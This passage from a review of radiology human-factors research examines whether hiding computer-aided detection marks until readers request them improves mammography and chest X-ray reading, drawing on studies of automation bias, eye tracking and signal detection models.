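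A study of chest X-rays by the same group made the same comparison, and it too changed both features at once. In *Computer-aided detection as a decision assistant in chest radiography*, Samulski, Snoeren and colleagues (2011) asked six non-radiologists to look for lung nodules in 223 images with OnGuard 5.0, a commercial program. In one condition, the program displayed the most suspicious locations without their scores. In the other, it showed a score only when the reader requested one at a particular place. CAD improved performance, and on-demand CAD was significantly better than displayed marks at low false-positive rates. This result makes it less likely that the advantage in mammography was due to chance or to a peculiarity of one program. However, the readers were not radiologists, and it remains unclear whether the advantage came from hiding the marks or showing the scores.

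### Thresholds, timing and repeated examinations

If the thresholds did differ, the six additional cancers with a stored region may not be enough to explain the average gain of about four. Their scores were too low to earn a displayed mark, so a query on one of them would have returned a weak result, which is a poor reason to recall a woman. Readers also probably found some of the six without help. The lower threshold could have helped more by making it safer to dismiss a shadow when a query returned nothing, because the software had no region for seven of the 80 cancers at that threshold, compared with 13 at the higher one. This advantage depends partly on hiding the marks, because displaying all the extra false marks would have given readers more to check.

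The two methods also differed in timing. Readers could consult on-demand CAD while still deciding, but they saw displayed marks only after recording and scoring their findings. Kunar suggests, in discussing a later experiment, that people who have committed to a judgment may dismiss a mark that contradicts it. The clinical rule against dropping a finding because CAD did not mark it may have added to this effect. If readers followed that rule in the experiment, a displayed mark could raise their suspicion of a region, but the absence of a mark could not lower it. An experimenter could remove the difference in timing by letting readers call up all the marks, without scores, at any point during the reading.

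Each reader also saw every examination twice, and Kunar points out that people search better when they have seen an image before. This repetition would favour on-demand CAD only if readers used it mainly in their second session. If the group balanced the order of the sessions, as it had in 2010, repetition may have improved all the results but would not explain the difference between them.

The unaided result has a related problem. Readers produced it in the session with displayed marks, knowing that the software would soon point out anything they had overlooked. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of an image before marks appeared than when no marks would follow. If the radiologists also searched less thoroughly, 0.57 understates their performance without CAD, and part of the five-point gain reflects a more careful search in the on-demand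 session. A separate session without CAD, as in 2010, would have avoided this problem.

### How the choice of cases may have favoured querying

Four in ten of the examinations contained a cancer. Both sessions used the same examinations, so this high prevalence could not by itself produce a difference between the designs, but it could reduce the number of errors that displayed marks are meant to prevent. Readers who expect many cancers search thoroughly, and the original screening readers had already found the cancer in 63 of the 80 cases, so there may have been few oversights left for the displayed marks to correct.

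At the same time, the set contained many difficult decisions. The original readers had recalled the woman in one in six of the cancer-free examinations, whereas screening programmes recall roughly 3% to 11% of healthy women on average. A region score is most useful for healthy tissue that looks like cancer. The mix of cases therefore suited software that helps with interpretation, and Kunar doubts that on-demand CAD would keep its advantage at low prevalence.

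Beyond this test set, large American studies had also found little or no benefit from displayed marks in everyday screening, where cancers are rare and readers have more opportunity to overlook one. In 2013, no comparable evidence from practice supported the advantage of on-demand CAD.

The study left out microcalcifications, so its result applies only to masses and distortions. Hupse and colleagues wrote that most radiologists consider CAD helpful for microcalcifications, which it detects with high sensitivity. Displayed marks might therefore have done better in a set of cases that included microcalcifications. The exclusion cannot explain why on-demand CAD did better for masses, but because of it, the study does not support hiding microcalcification marks. A clinic could display those marks and show the marks for masses only on request.

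### The researchers' explanation

Hupse and colleagues attribute the gain to better decisions about regions that readers had already found. Most radiologists queried only a limited number of places, so they saw fewer false marks. The region scores generally agreed with the readers' own opinions. The researchers write that when the two differed, readers "were alerted and paid more attention", which may have led to better decisions.

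The explanation based on disagreement is plausible, but it depends on the scores. A reader who thinks a shadow is harmless but sees a high score has a reason to look again, whether the score appears on request or from the start. Only the reduction in false marks depends on hiding them. In the 2011 report, Karssemeijer and colleagues gave this reduction more weight. They wrote that readers preferred on-demand CAD and had more confidence in it because irrelevant false marks did not distract them.

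The readers' average performance hardly changed when the marks appeared, although one might expect it to fall if false marks had misled them. Perhaps correct marks helped with some cancers while false marks led to mistakes elsewhere, and the two effects cancelled out. Or the readers may have dismissed nearly all the marks, as radiologists did in the study where they rejected 97.4% of them. In that case, hiding the marks could still be valuable, because readers may be more willing to consider marks they see less often and only where they want them. The readers' stated preference fits this idea, but it is evidence of their attitude to the software, not their accuracy.

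The experiment could not show whether hiding marks protects the reader's search. Displayed marks appeared only after readers had searched the images and recorded their findings, so false marks could not have distracted them during that first search.

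## What visible incorrect marks do to radiologists

On-demand CAD is meant to protect readers from incorrect software output, so its value depends on how much harm that output does when readers see it without asking for it. The harm best supported by experiments with radiologists is that they dismiss cancers the software has not marked. Experienced radiologists are better at resisting false marks, and there is little evidence that marks narrow radiologists' search.

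Many papers call anchoring on software output automation bias. Wrong output can mislead a reader in three ways:

- The reader accepts a false mark and recalls a healthy woman.
- The reader notices a cancer but dismisses it because the software has not marked it.
- Marks draw the reader's search away from the rest of the image, so the reader never notices an unmarked cancer.

Accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish a dismissed cancer from one the reader never noticed.

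### Ten screening readers with and without marks

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without software and, six weeks later, read them again with a commercial program from the company Lunit. The program displayed a mark and a region score wherever the score was at least 10 out of 100. The researchers deliberately chose many cases in which the software was wrong:

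| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Cancer that the software marked | 26 |
| Cancer that the software missed | 14 |
| No cancer, but a false mark | 14 |
| No cancer and no mark | 6 |

The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the software missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software, or from ten cancers to between five and six. For the 14 healthy women with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers recalled fewer of these women when they could see the false marks.

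One case in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why. The software placed three marks on a healthy woman's mammogram, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers reported something suspicious without the software, but only two did so with it. Such low scores may have reassured readers that the marked tissue was harmless.

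Both changes could also come from a general reluctance to recall women in the second round. The unaided round always came first, so the software was not the only difference between the rounds. Sensitivity for the 26 marked cancers would help separate the explanations, because a general reluctance should lower it too, but the abstract does not give that figure.

The eye tracking showed much smaller changes. In the cases with missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) per second with the software and 0.47 without it, a difference of less than one fixation in a 25-second reading. In the cases with false marks, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, according to the abstract, but AuntMinnie reports this change for the cases with missed cancers.

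Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers concluded readers missed lesions because they searched less when the software failed to highlight the right area. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, likewise writes that the gaze data explained the mechanism. That conclusion is too strong. Readers' rate of fixations fell by only 6%, yet they missed nearly half the cancers they had found unaided. The rate also does not show whether a reader's eyes reached the cancer. Some readers may have looked straight at it and dismissed it because it had no mark.

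The journal *Radiology* published the full study in July 2026. Hall and AuntMinnie both covered it as new research on automation bias, but their articles add no independent evidence. The experiment shows that experienced readers can miss many cancers in this way. It doesn't show how many they would miss in a clinic, because they had little experience with such software and its output was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases.

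Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, so Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to reduce missed cancers without adding marks. Those two aims conflict when marks are displayed, so the Nijmegen group lowered its threshold only for hidden marks.

### More evidence that readers dismiss unmarked cancers

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports an older experiment that found a similar loss. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with CAD, and 19 different readers examined the same sets without it. Half the sets contained a cancer, and the researchers included an unusually large share of cancers for which the software's output was wrong. Average sensitivity was lower in the group with CAD, especially for cancers that the software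 had failed to mark correctly. No one read the same mammograms twice, so the order of sessions cannot explain this result, but the two groups may have differed in skill.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a larger set of cases and did not select them for the software's errors. Three Swedish breast radiologists assessed 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. Two radiologists read each examination, and two then discussed any that either had flagged. They did this first without software, then six weeks later with another version of the Lunit output, which included marks, region scores and an examination score.

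Discussion between two radiologists did not cancel out the software's influence. After the discussions, sensitivity fell from 81% without the software to 75% with it, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. With the software, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found unaided and found 16 that they had missed without it.

With the software, readers changed 168 readings from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. If they had just been inconsistent between sessions, the two numbers would have been similar. Of the 168 reversals, 111 involved healthy women and 57 involved women with cancer. Nearly all were for findings that the readers had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. Readers also reversed their readings more readily for subtle signs, such as distorted tissue, than for calcifications.

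Al-Bazzaz and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards the software's own balance between missed cancers and false alarms. On its own, the software had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, so it flagged far fewer healthy women than the radiologists did. Readers who move towards that balance will miss some cancers but avoid recalling many healthy women. The reassurance was correct about twice as often as it was wrong, even though half the women had cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, reassurance about a suspicious shadow would be correct far more often. The fall in sensitivity alone therefore overstates the harm, although this does not help the women whose cancers readers dismiss.

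### What happens when the software's rating is deliberately wrong

Real software makes errors on particular kinds of tissue that readers may also find difficult, so a reader's mistake may not be due to the software. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI system was rating mammograms in BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for describing breast findings. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

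| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct (%) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to accept a category that was too high. Their mean score on the study's measure of this bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

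These gaps may include the benefit of correct suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones, because the experiment compared the two without an unaided reading as a baseline. A reader could also choose the wrong category without making the wrong decision about recall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures cannot be applied directly to clinical practice. The experiment is still strong evidence that radiologists anchor on a plain verdict about a whole examination, which is harder to ignore than an outline around one shadow.

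Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the software's output, to protect against anchoring, but Pesapane's own experiment gives this advice little support. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with software ratings, 30% of which the researchers had shifted by one category. When the radiologists saw the rating first, they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they first read the mammogram unaided, they changed a correct reading to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

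The small difference between those figures probably overstates how much an unaided first look protects radiologists. Some who saw the wrong rating first would have made the same mistake without it, whereas everyone in the second count had started with the right answer. On-demand CAD also relies on an unaided first look, and this result suggests that such a look does not prevent anchoring once the reader sees a wrong rating.

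Both rates fell to about 17% when radiologists were also given heatmaps showing which areas of the image influenced the rating. They used the heatmaps in their last session with the same mammograms, so familiarity may have contributed. Dratsch proposed another safeguard to RSNA, showing a confidence level for each output. That might help readers discount a weak mark, but it would not help them find a cancer the software had left unmarked.

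Outside these simulations, radiologists often reject alarms that only the software raises. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial with about 55,000 women, software acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists. They recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the software flagged and 14.2% of those whom only a radiologist flagged, according to the trade site DOTmed. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* similarly found that second readers were more likely to correct a wrong first opinion when it came from software than from a colleague.

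### Three radiologists and boxes on chest X-rays

There is less evidence about where radiologists look. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists with 11, five and one years of experience look for lung nodules and masses in 180 chest X-rays. The researchers simulated CAD by drawing boxes on the images, with deliberate errors that gave the boxes 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The radiologists knew these figures. They read all the images with the boxes and, at least two weeks later, without them.

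The gaze analysis included only the 96 images in which a box correctly marked a lesion. With the boxes, readers' eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. Readers also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, so there was no sign that they neglected the rest of the image.

The boxes are a credible reason why readers looked at the lesions sooner, but the order of the sessions may partly explain why they searched more of the lungs with boxes. The session without boxes came later, when familiarity should have helped readers reach the lesions faster, yet they took longer to reach them. They also finished sooner and covered less of the lungs in that session, which could be because readers work faster and search less on a second pass.

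Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* that radiologists with AI looked longer at lesions but looked at less of the breast. Neither result shows what happens when a mark is in the wrong place. Laboratory search experiments have tested this directly, but mostly with people who are not radiologists.

Matsumoto and colleagues' accuracy results do cover incorrect boxes, and they differ sharply between readers. Their percentages correspond to these counts, with the result without boxes given first:

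| Correct readings | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion with a correct box (of 96) | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| Lesion without a correct box (of 24) | 14 → 17 | 16 → 2 | 11 → 13 |
| No lesion, but a false box (of 12) | 12 → 11 | 7 → 2 | 12 → 10 |
| No lesion and no box (of 48) | 45 → 35 | 31 → 47 | 46 → 42 |

Radiologist 2 almost always followed the boxes and found only two of the 24 lesions that had no correct box. The other two radiologists found slightly more of these lesions when boxes were visible elsewhere in the set. Averaging the three results would suggest a moderate drop in detection, which none of the radiologists had.

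Radiologist 2's overall sensitivity rose from 79.2% to 80.8% and specificity from 63.3% to 81.7%, because copying software that is right 80% of the time helped on most images. A hospital that checked only these totals would miss the problem. Three readers are enough to show that such heavy reliance can occur, but not how common it is among radiologists or whether it depends on experience.

### What hiding the marks could prevent

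The studies of radiologists provide little evidence that displayed marks cause many misses by steering the reader's search. Hiding the marks could, in principle, prevent this steering, unless the reader queries regions early and lets the results guide the rest of the search.

Hiding marks unless readers query them also keeps many false marks out of view, but it does not protect readers who already suspect a harmless shadow, query it and receive a high score. These readers see the false mark when they are most likely to believe it.

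The hardest harm for on-demand CAD to prevent is readers dismissing cancers that the software missed. Readers who feel sure about a cancer can report it without learning that the software missed it, so hiding the marks protects them from false reassurance. Readers who are unsure will probably query the lesion, and from an empty result they learn the same thing as from a display with no mark there. Almost all the changes of mind among Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' readers concerned findings of middling suspicion, which readers have most reason to query. On-demand CAD may therefore leave much of this harm in place. A lower threshold would replace some empty results with low-scoring marks, but the case of the healthy woman in Taib and colleagues' experiment suggests that readers can find a low score reassuring too.

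## Whether hiding the marks keeps visual search independent

Displayed marks could disturb a search by drawing the reader's eyes to the wrong places or making the reader stop too soon. Hiding them should prevent both. Psychologists have tested these ideas mostly with students and artificial images, which let them decide which targets the software misses. In several experiments, people with displayed marks looked at less of the image or missed more of the unmarked targets. In one experiment, students who saw the software's result only after a click did not miss extra targets. This may have more to do with how they judged unmarked targets than with how they searched.

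### Measuring how much of an image someone has searched

People see fine detail only close to the point they are looking at. Researchers therefore draw a circle around each fixation and treat the area inside it as searched. Coverage is the share of the image that lies inside at least one circle. If people cover as much of an image with CAD as without it, the software has not made their search less complete, although it may have changed the order in which they looked at things.

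Coverage depends on the size of the circle. Du-Crow and colleagues at the University of Manchester used a radius of 2.5 degrees of visual angle. Their participants sat 73 centimetres from the screen, so each circle was about 6.4 centimetres wide and covered roughly 7% of the image. A person can look that close to a faint target without noticing it, so coverage overstates how much people notice. Comparing coverage with and without CAD is more informative than either figure alone, because the same overstatement affects both.

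### The 2012 experiments with displayed marks

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 untrained observers in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* The observers searched for a target in images full of visual noise, and half the images contained one. A simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors (objects that resembled targets).

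In the first of two experiments, the marks mainly showed observers where a target might be. With the marks, observers detected targets better overall but missed more of the unmarked ones. Both results are possible because three-quarters of the targets were marked. If the marks raised detection from 70% to 90% for those targets and lowered it from 70% to 50% for the rest, overall detection would still rise to 80%.

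In the second experiment, the marks were mainly meant to help observers decide whether an object was a target. They brought no clear benefit, and observers did not miss significantly more of the unmarked targets. Yet in both experiments, observers with CAD covered less of the image than observers without it.

The researchers concluded that marks can make people confident enough to stop searching early. That explanation fits the first experiment better than the second, where coverage fell without a clear rise in misses. Perhaps the objects in the second experiment were easy to spot, so observers could skip much of the background without missing them. Lower coverage is therefore a sign that marks changed the search, but it doesn't prove that people missed anything as a result.

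In the first experiment, hiding the marks might have prevented the extra misses of unmarked targets, but observers would have lost the larger gain from seeing where to look.

Radiologists may respond differently from untrained observers. In the chest X-ray study by Matsumoto and colleagues, radiologists searched more of the lungs when boxes were displayed, although the order of the sessions may have contributed. The researchers note that few studies have measured how CAD changes visual search.

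### Searching less because marks will follow

Even when marks appear only after an unaided first look, knowing that they will appear could make the reader less thorough. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* with 52 non-experts. Each person looked for clusters of microcalcifications in 100 synthetic images with CAD and 100 without it. Eye tracking, available for 48 of them, showed that they looked at significantly less of the image before the marks appeared than when no marks would follow.

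Once they had seen the marks, participants found more of the marked targets than they had without CAD. Despite the less thorough first look, their detection of unmarked targets did not change significantly, but the study may have been too small to detect a drop. In later experiments with the same images and setup, Du-Crow and colleagues left only four of every 40 targets unmarked. If the 2019 study did the same, its 52 participants made only 208 attempts at unmarked targets in each condition, and it could easily have missed a fall of five percentage points.

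The false marks significantly lowered specificity. Participants looked at a median of 48 false marks and accepted about 14% of them.

Readers who expect the software to mark the image have a reason to search less, because it will check the whole image and may mark whatever they overlooked. On-demand CAD doesn't give them the same incentive, because its results stay hidden in any part of the image they skip. Skipping a part is therefore as risky as it would be without CAD. In the later Manchester experiments, coverage was indeed about the same with on-demand CAD (66%) as without it (65%).

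The incentive could return if the workstation displayed the most suspicious unopened regions at the end, as the Nijmegen group proposed. Readers who knew these regions would appear might search less carefully at first.

### Rare targets and results shown after a click

Cancers are far rarer in screening than targets were in the 2012 experiments, so Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, tested CAD at 50% and 10% prevalence. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, students at the University of Utah looked for two lines that met to form a perfect T among Ls and imperfect Ts, across 384 images.

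Thirty students did the task with displayed marks and without CAD at each prevalence. Another 31 then did the same task with on-demand CAD in place of displayed marks. When they selected a location in the image, a text box showed the software's result for that location.

| Design | Half of images contained a target | A tenth of images contained a target |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed marks | Students missed more of the unmarked targets | The increase in misses was larger |
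| On-demand CAD | No extra misses of unmarked targets and no overall benefit | No extra misses of unmarked targets and a small overall benefit |

The benefit at low prevalence is encouraging for on-demand CAD, because the Nijmegen group's evidence came from sets in which at least a third of the examinations contained a cancer. But the benefit was small, and it came from a student experiment in which targets were still about 20 times as common as cancers are in screening.

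Radiologists using CAD can also miss more of the cancers it doesn't mark. Taplin and colleagues found that radiologists detected 37.4% of unmarked cancers without CAD and 30.1% with it, according to the trade publication Patient Care. For marked cancers, the figures were 82.7% and 83.1%. With CAD, the radiologists therefore found about a fifth fewer of the unmarked cancers and almost no more of the marked ones. The unmarked cancers were also much harder to find without CAD, so a fair test must compare detection of the same cancers with and without it, as this one did.

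### Why people might reject an unmarked target

Drew and colleagues suggest that displayed marks change people's criterion, or how much evidence they need before reporting a target. In a passage that AuntMinnie quotes, they write that people who expect marks may "adopt a more conservative criterion for any item that was not marked". If so, a student could look straight at an unmarked T and reject it.

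Such caution is reasonable. In the 2012 experiments, the software left 25% of targets and 90% of distractors unmarked. A missing mark therefore multiplies the odds that an object is a target by 0.25/0.90, or about 0.28, while a mark multiplies them by 0.75/0.10, or 7.5. An observer who thinks an object has a 50% chance of being a target should lower that to 22% if the object is unmarked and raise it to 88% if it is marked.

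A simple model shows how this affects misses. Let x be the strength of the evidence that an object is a target. For distractors, x follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For targets, the mean is 3. Let p be the share of images that contain a target, and let k be the factor for the software's result: 7.5 for a mark, 0.28 for a missing mark and 1 if there is no CAD. A person who judges one object per image, and considers misses and false alarms equally bad, should report a target when x exceeds

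c = 1.5 + (1/3) ln[(1 − p)/(p·k)].

The model gives these miss rates:

| Share of images with a target | No CAD | Target has a mark | Target has no mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 1% | 14% |
| 10% | 22% | 8% | 37% |

A missing mark raises the miss rate by about 7 percentage points when targets are common and by about 15 when they are rare, even though people give the mark the same weight in both cases. The increase is larger when targets are rare because people already demand strong evidence, and demanding even more makes them miss more of the targets.

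In this model, marks on targets also help more at low prevalence, cutting the miss rate from 22% to 8%. That could explain why on-demand CAD helped the students only when targets were rare.

The model leaves out search by assuming that the person has looked at the object. It still produces extra misses of unmarked targets, and more of them as targets become rarer. The pattern of misses in the 2020 experiment therefore does not show that displayed marks disturbed the students' search.

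The model does not explain why the extra misses of unmarked targets disappeared with on-demand CAD. An empty query gives the same information as a missing mark, so a student who weighed it correctly would have rejected just as many unmarked targets. Perhaps students committed to an object when they selected it, before they saw the software's result. The absence of a mark may also be less persuasive when no other object on the screen has one. Either explanation would mean that on-demand CAD worked partly because students gave an empty result less weight than it deserved.

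### Explanations based on attention

Marks might instead cause misses by changing where people look or how long they keep looking. In the experiments in *Sensitive to a T*, a Macquarie University thesis, people searched for a T among Ls in noisy images. When a mark fell on an L and the T was unmarked, they missed more Ts than they did without CAD but made fewer false alarms. The thesis concludes that the mark captured their attention. The other explanation it considered, that people relied too heavily on the marks, might have led them to report more of the marked Ls.

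A stricter criterion for unmarked objects would also produce more misses and fewer false alarms, so this result doesn't rule out Drew and colleagues' explanation. Another experiment in the thesis gives that explanation some support. The software's output didn't point to a location, so no mark could draw people's eyes, but the output still changed how often they missed targets.

A mark may also lead people to end a search early. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) found that people did this when a usually reliable cue pointed to something other than the target. Unreliable cues did not have the same effect. Moher and colleagues note that people remember poorly where they have looked and can seldom check every item, so they have to decide when to stop without knowing what they haven't checked. A reliable cue could lead them to think they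 have searched enough when they have not.

Gaze recordings can help separate these explanations. People who have changed their criterion should look at the unmarked target before rejecting it, while people whose attention was captured by a mark, or who stopped early because of one, should often never look at the target. The lower coverage in the 2012 experiments suggests that early stopping plays some part. Taib and colleagues' experiment gives more support to a change in judgment, because readers missed many more of the unmarked cancers although their eye movements barely changed.

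Computer-aided detection marks may affect both where readers look and how much evidence they need before reporting a finding. Hiding the marks until a reader asks for them would do more to prevent the effect on attention, because a query that returns no mark can still make the reader less willing to report a finding.

### Weaknesses in the evidence for hiding the marks

Drew and colleagues compared each design with no CAD but, as Kunar points out, never compared the two designs with each other. Different students used each design, and the second group joined only after the first experiment had finished. The results therefore suggest that hiding the marks removed the disadvantage, but they do not measure the difference between the designs.

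There may also have been very few unmarked targets. If the researchers divided the 384 images equally among the four blocks, each low-prevalence block contained about ten targets. If the software missed a quarter of them, as it did in 2012, each student saw only two or three unmarked targets per low-prevalence block. A modest harmful effect could have gone unnoticed with so few. The experiment with displayed marks had the same limitation and still found a harmful effect, so the on-demand experiment would probably have detected one of similar size.

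The students earned points for good performance, which can affect their criterion. Radiologists have reason to treat a missed cancer as much worse than an unnecessary recall, so they should accept weaker evidence than someone who loses the same number of points for either error. This could partly offset the difference in prevalence between the laboratory and the clinic. With five cancers per thousand examinations, the term (1 − p)/p in the model is 199. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, dividing by 20 gives an effective value of about 10, close to the value of 9 for students at 10% prevalence with equal penalties. A laboratory task with 10% prevalence may therefore reproduce a radiologist's criterion fairly well, though not the experience of reading hundreds of normal mammograms in a row.

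The images are harder to relate to practice. A perfect T has an exact definition, while a cancer can look almost identical to normal tissue. Radiologists also know where cancers tend to appear and can compare the two breasts, which lets them search without relying on marks. Students searching for a T among Ls have no such guide, so marks may influence their search more.

Sabo and Sarno (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Use of Computer-aided Detection Systems*, compared the designs directly, and displayed marks did better. They randomly assigned 50 students to five groups and had them look for a T among Ls in 13-layer displays modelled on three-dimensional breast images. One group saw circles around likely targets, and another saw circles with probability estimates. The on-demand group had to request the circles and estimates on each display. A fourth group received only an overall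 rating of the display, and the fifth had no CAD.

Students in the two groups with displayed marks found 39% more targets on average than the other three groups and responded about 17 seconds faster. Students with on-demand CAD did not differ significantly from those without CAD. With roughly ten students per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from on-demand CAD, but probably not one as large as the benefit from displayed marks.

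These results do not contradict those of Drew and colleagues, because Sabo and Sarno mainly measured the share of all targets that students found, not the share of unmarked targets. Displayed marks could raise the total while making students miss more of the unmarked targets, as they did in the first experiment of 2012. The on-demand design was also coarser, since one request revealed all the circles. Students who made that request saw the same kind of information as those who automatically received circles with probability estimates. The on-demand group still found far fewer targets, possibly because many of its students did not ask for the marks or asked too late for them to help.

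## When readers may ask for help and mostly do not

In two experiments that Kunar published in 2022, students who could ask for CAD marks on mammograms did so for about a third of the images. They missed more cancers than when the marks appeared from the start, but raised fewer false alarms. In the second experiment, students missed fewer cancers when the marks always appeared after they gave a first answer than when the marks appeared from the start. These are the strongest results against on-demand CAD, but the students could ask for marks only on a whole image, not on a region.

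### A thousand mammograms and a hundred cancers

For the first experiment, Kunar recruited 20 students at the University of Warwick who had no training in reading mammograms. The images were normal mammograms from a public database. Kunar added a mass to a tenth of them, copied from one of four real cancer cases. Each mass went at a random place in the breast where it would be easy to recognise once someone looked at it. The students first practised by pointing out the cancers on 12 mammograms.

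A simulated CAD system drew a red box on some of the images:

| Image | Mark | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | On the cancer | 60 |
| Cancer | Somewhere else in the breast | 20 |
| Cancer | None | 20 |
| No cancer | False mark | 225 |
| No cancer | None | 675 |

Most of the boxes were wrong, but an image with a box had a 26% chance of containing a cancer, compared with 3% for an image without one.

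Each student read 1,000 images in each of two sessions of about two hours. In one session, the box appeared with the image. In the other, students first said whether the unmarked image contained a cancer, then chose, when prompted, whether to check with CAD. If they did, the image came back with its box, or without one if the software had marked nothing, and they answered again. Otherwise, they went on to the next image. Half the students started with each design.

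### Requests on a third of the images

The students asked for CAD on 34.3% of the images. That could have been enough if they had mostly asked about images with cancers, but they asked about 39.9% of those and 34.5% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. With only 19 students in the analysis, the experiment could have missed a modest preference for images with cancers. (The overall rate ought to lie between the other two, so Kunar probably averaged them in different ways.)

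A student who has overlooked a cancer has no more reason to ask for help than one looking at a normal image. If students were equally likely to ask regardless of what the software had marked, they saw only about 24 of its 60 correct marks and judged the other 36 or so marked cancers without help.

### More missed cancers and fewer false alarms

Students missed 32% of the cancers when they could ask for the computer's marks and 26% when the marks appeared from the start. They raised false alarms on 17% of the cancer-free images when they could ask and on 30% when the marks appeared from the start. At those rates, in a set of 1,000 images that includes 100 with cancer, students who could ask would miss six more cancers and raise 117 fewer false alarms.

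The extra misses were mainly among correctly marked cancers, as one would expect if students never saw most of the marks. When the mark was misplaced or absent, the two designs did not differ significantly. Hiding the marks therefore did not clearly help students find the cancers that the software got wrong, although that is one of the main reasons for hiding them.

Kunar attributes the drop in false alarms to the many false marks that students never saw. When students asked for help and a false mark appeared, they raised more false alarms than when false marks were shown automatically. The comparison is not entirely fair, because students chose which images to check, probably the ones they already found suspicious. But it suggests that asking for a mark does not make people better at rejecting it.

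False alarms also decreased on images that had no mark in either design, so unseen false marks cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the frequent boxes in the other session made students more willing to report a cancer on any image.

Some of the cancers that students "found" may have been lucky guesses. They only had to say whether an image contained a cancer, so an answer counted as correct even if they were worried about harmless tissue elsewhere. Suppose that students who overlooked a cancer still answered "cancer" as often as they did on cancer-free images. If H is the share of cancer images they reported and F is their false alarm rate, the share of cancers they really found is

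(H − F)/(1 − F).

This correction almost eliminates the difference, giving 63% with displayed marks and 61% with marks on request. It is probably too strong, because the difference was largest for correctly marked cancers, where the box led students to the right place. Asking students to click on the cancer would have shown whether they had found it, and Kunar recommends this for future experiments.

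### Telling ability from caution

The earlier model of unmarked targets came from signal detection theory, which separates readers' ability to tell cancer from normal tissue from their willingness to report it. The distance between the mean evidence for images with and without a cancer, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). The criterion, c, is zero halfway between the two means, and higher for more cautious readers, who demand more evidence. The formulas are

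d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution lies. The overall rates from the first experiment give these results:

| Design | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed marks | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.643 | −0.524 | 1.17 | −0.06 |
| Marks on request | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.468 | −0.954 | 1.42 | 0.24 |

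On these figures, students who could ask for marks were more cautious and slightly better at telling the two kinds of image apart.

Kunar's own analysis, which compared values for each student and each kind of mark, found no difference in d′ (p = 0.98). Converting rates to z-values before averaging them can give a different answer from averaging the rates first. The criterion result is harder to understand. Kunar found that students were slightly less cautious when they could ask for marks, although they missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which both normally indicate more caution. Neither calculation suggests that the on-demand design made students worse at distinguishing cancer from normal tissue, but it did change which errors they made.

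### Marks that always follow a first answer

In the second experiment, 20 students read one set of images with the marks displayed. In the other session, they first answered without marks, then always saw the software's result and answered again. This is essentially the order that the FDA requires in American clinics. Some students may have taken part in both experiments, since Kunar did not exclude earlier participants and the data were anonymous.

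| Cancers missed | Marks from the start | Marks after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 29% | 21% |
| Correctly marked cancers | 6% | 11% |

False alarms did not differ significantly between the two designs. The improvement came from images in which the software had marked the wrong place. The designs did not differ significantly for unmarked cancers.

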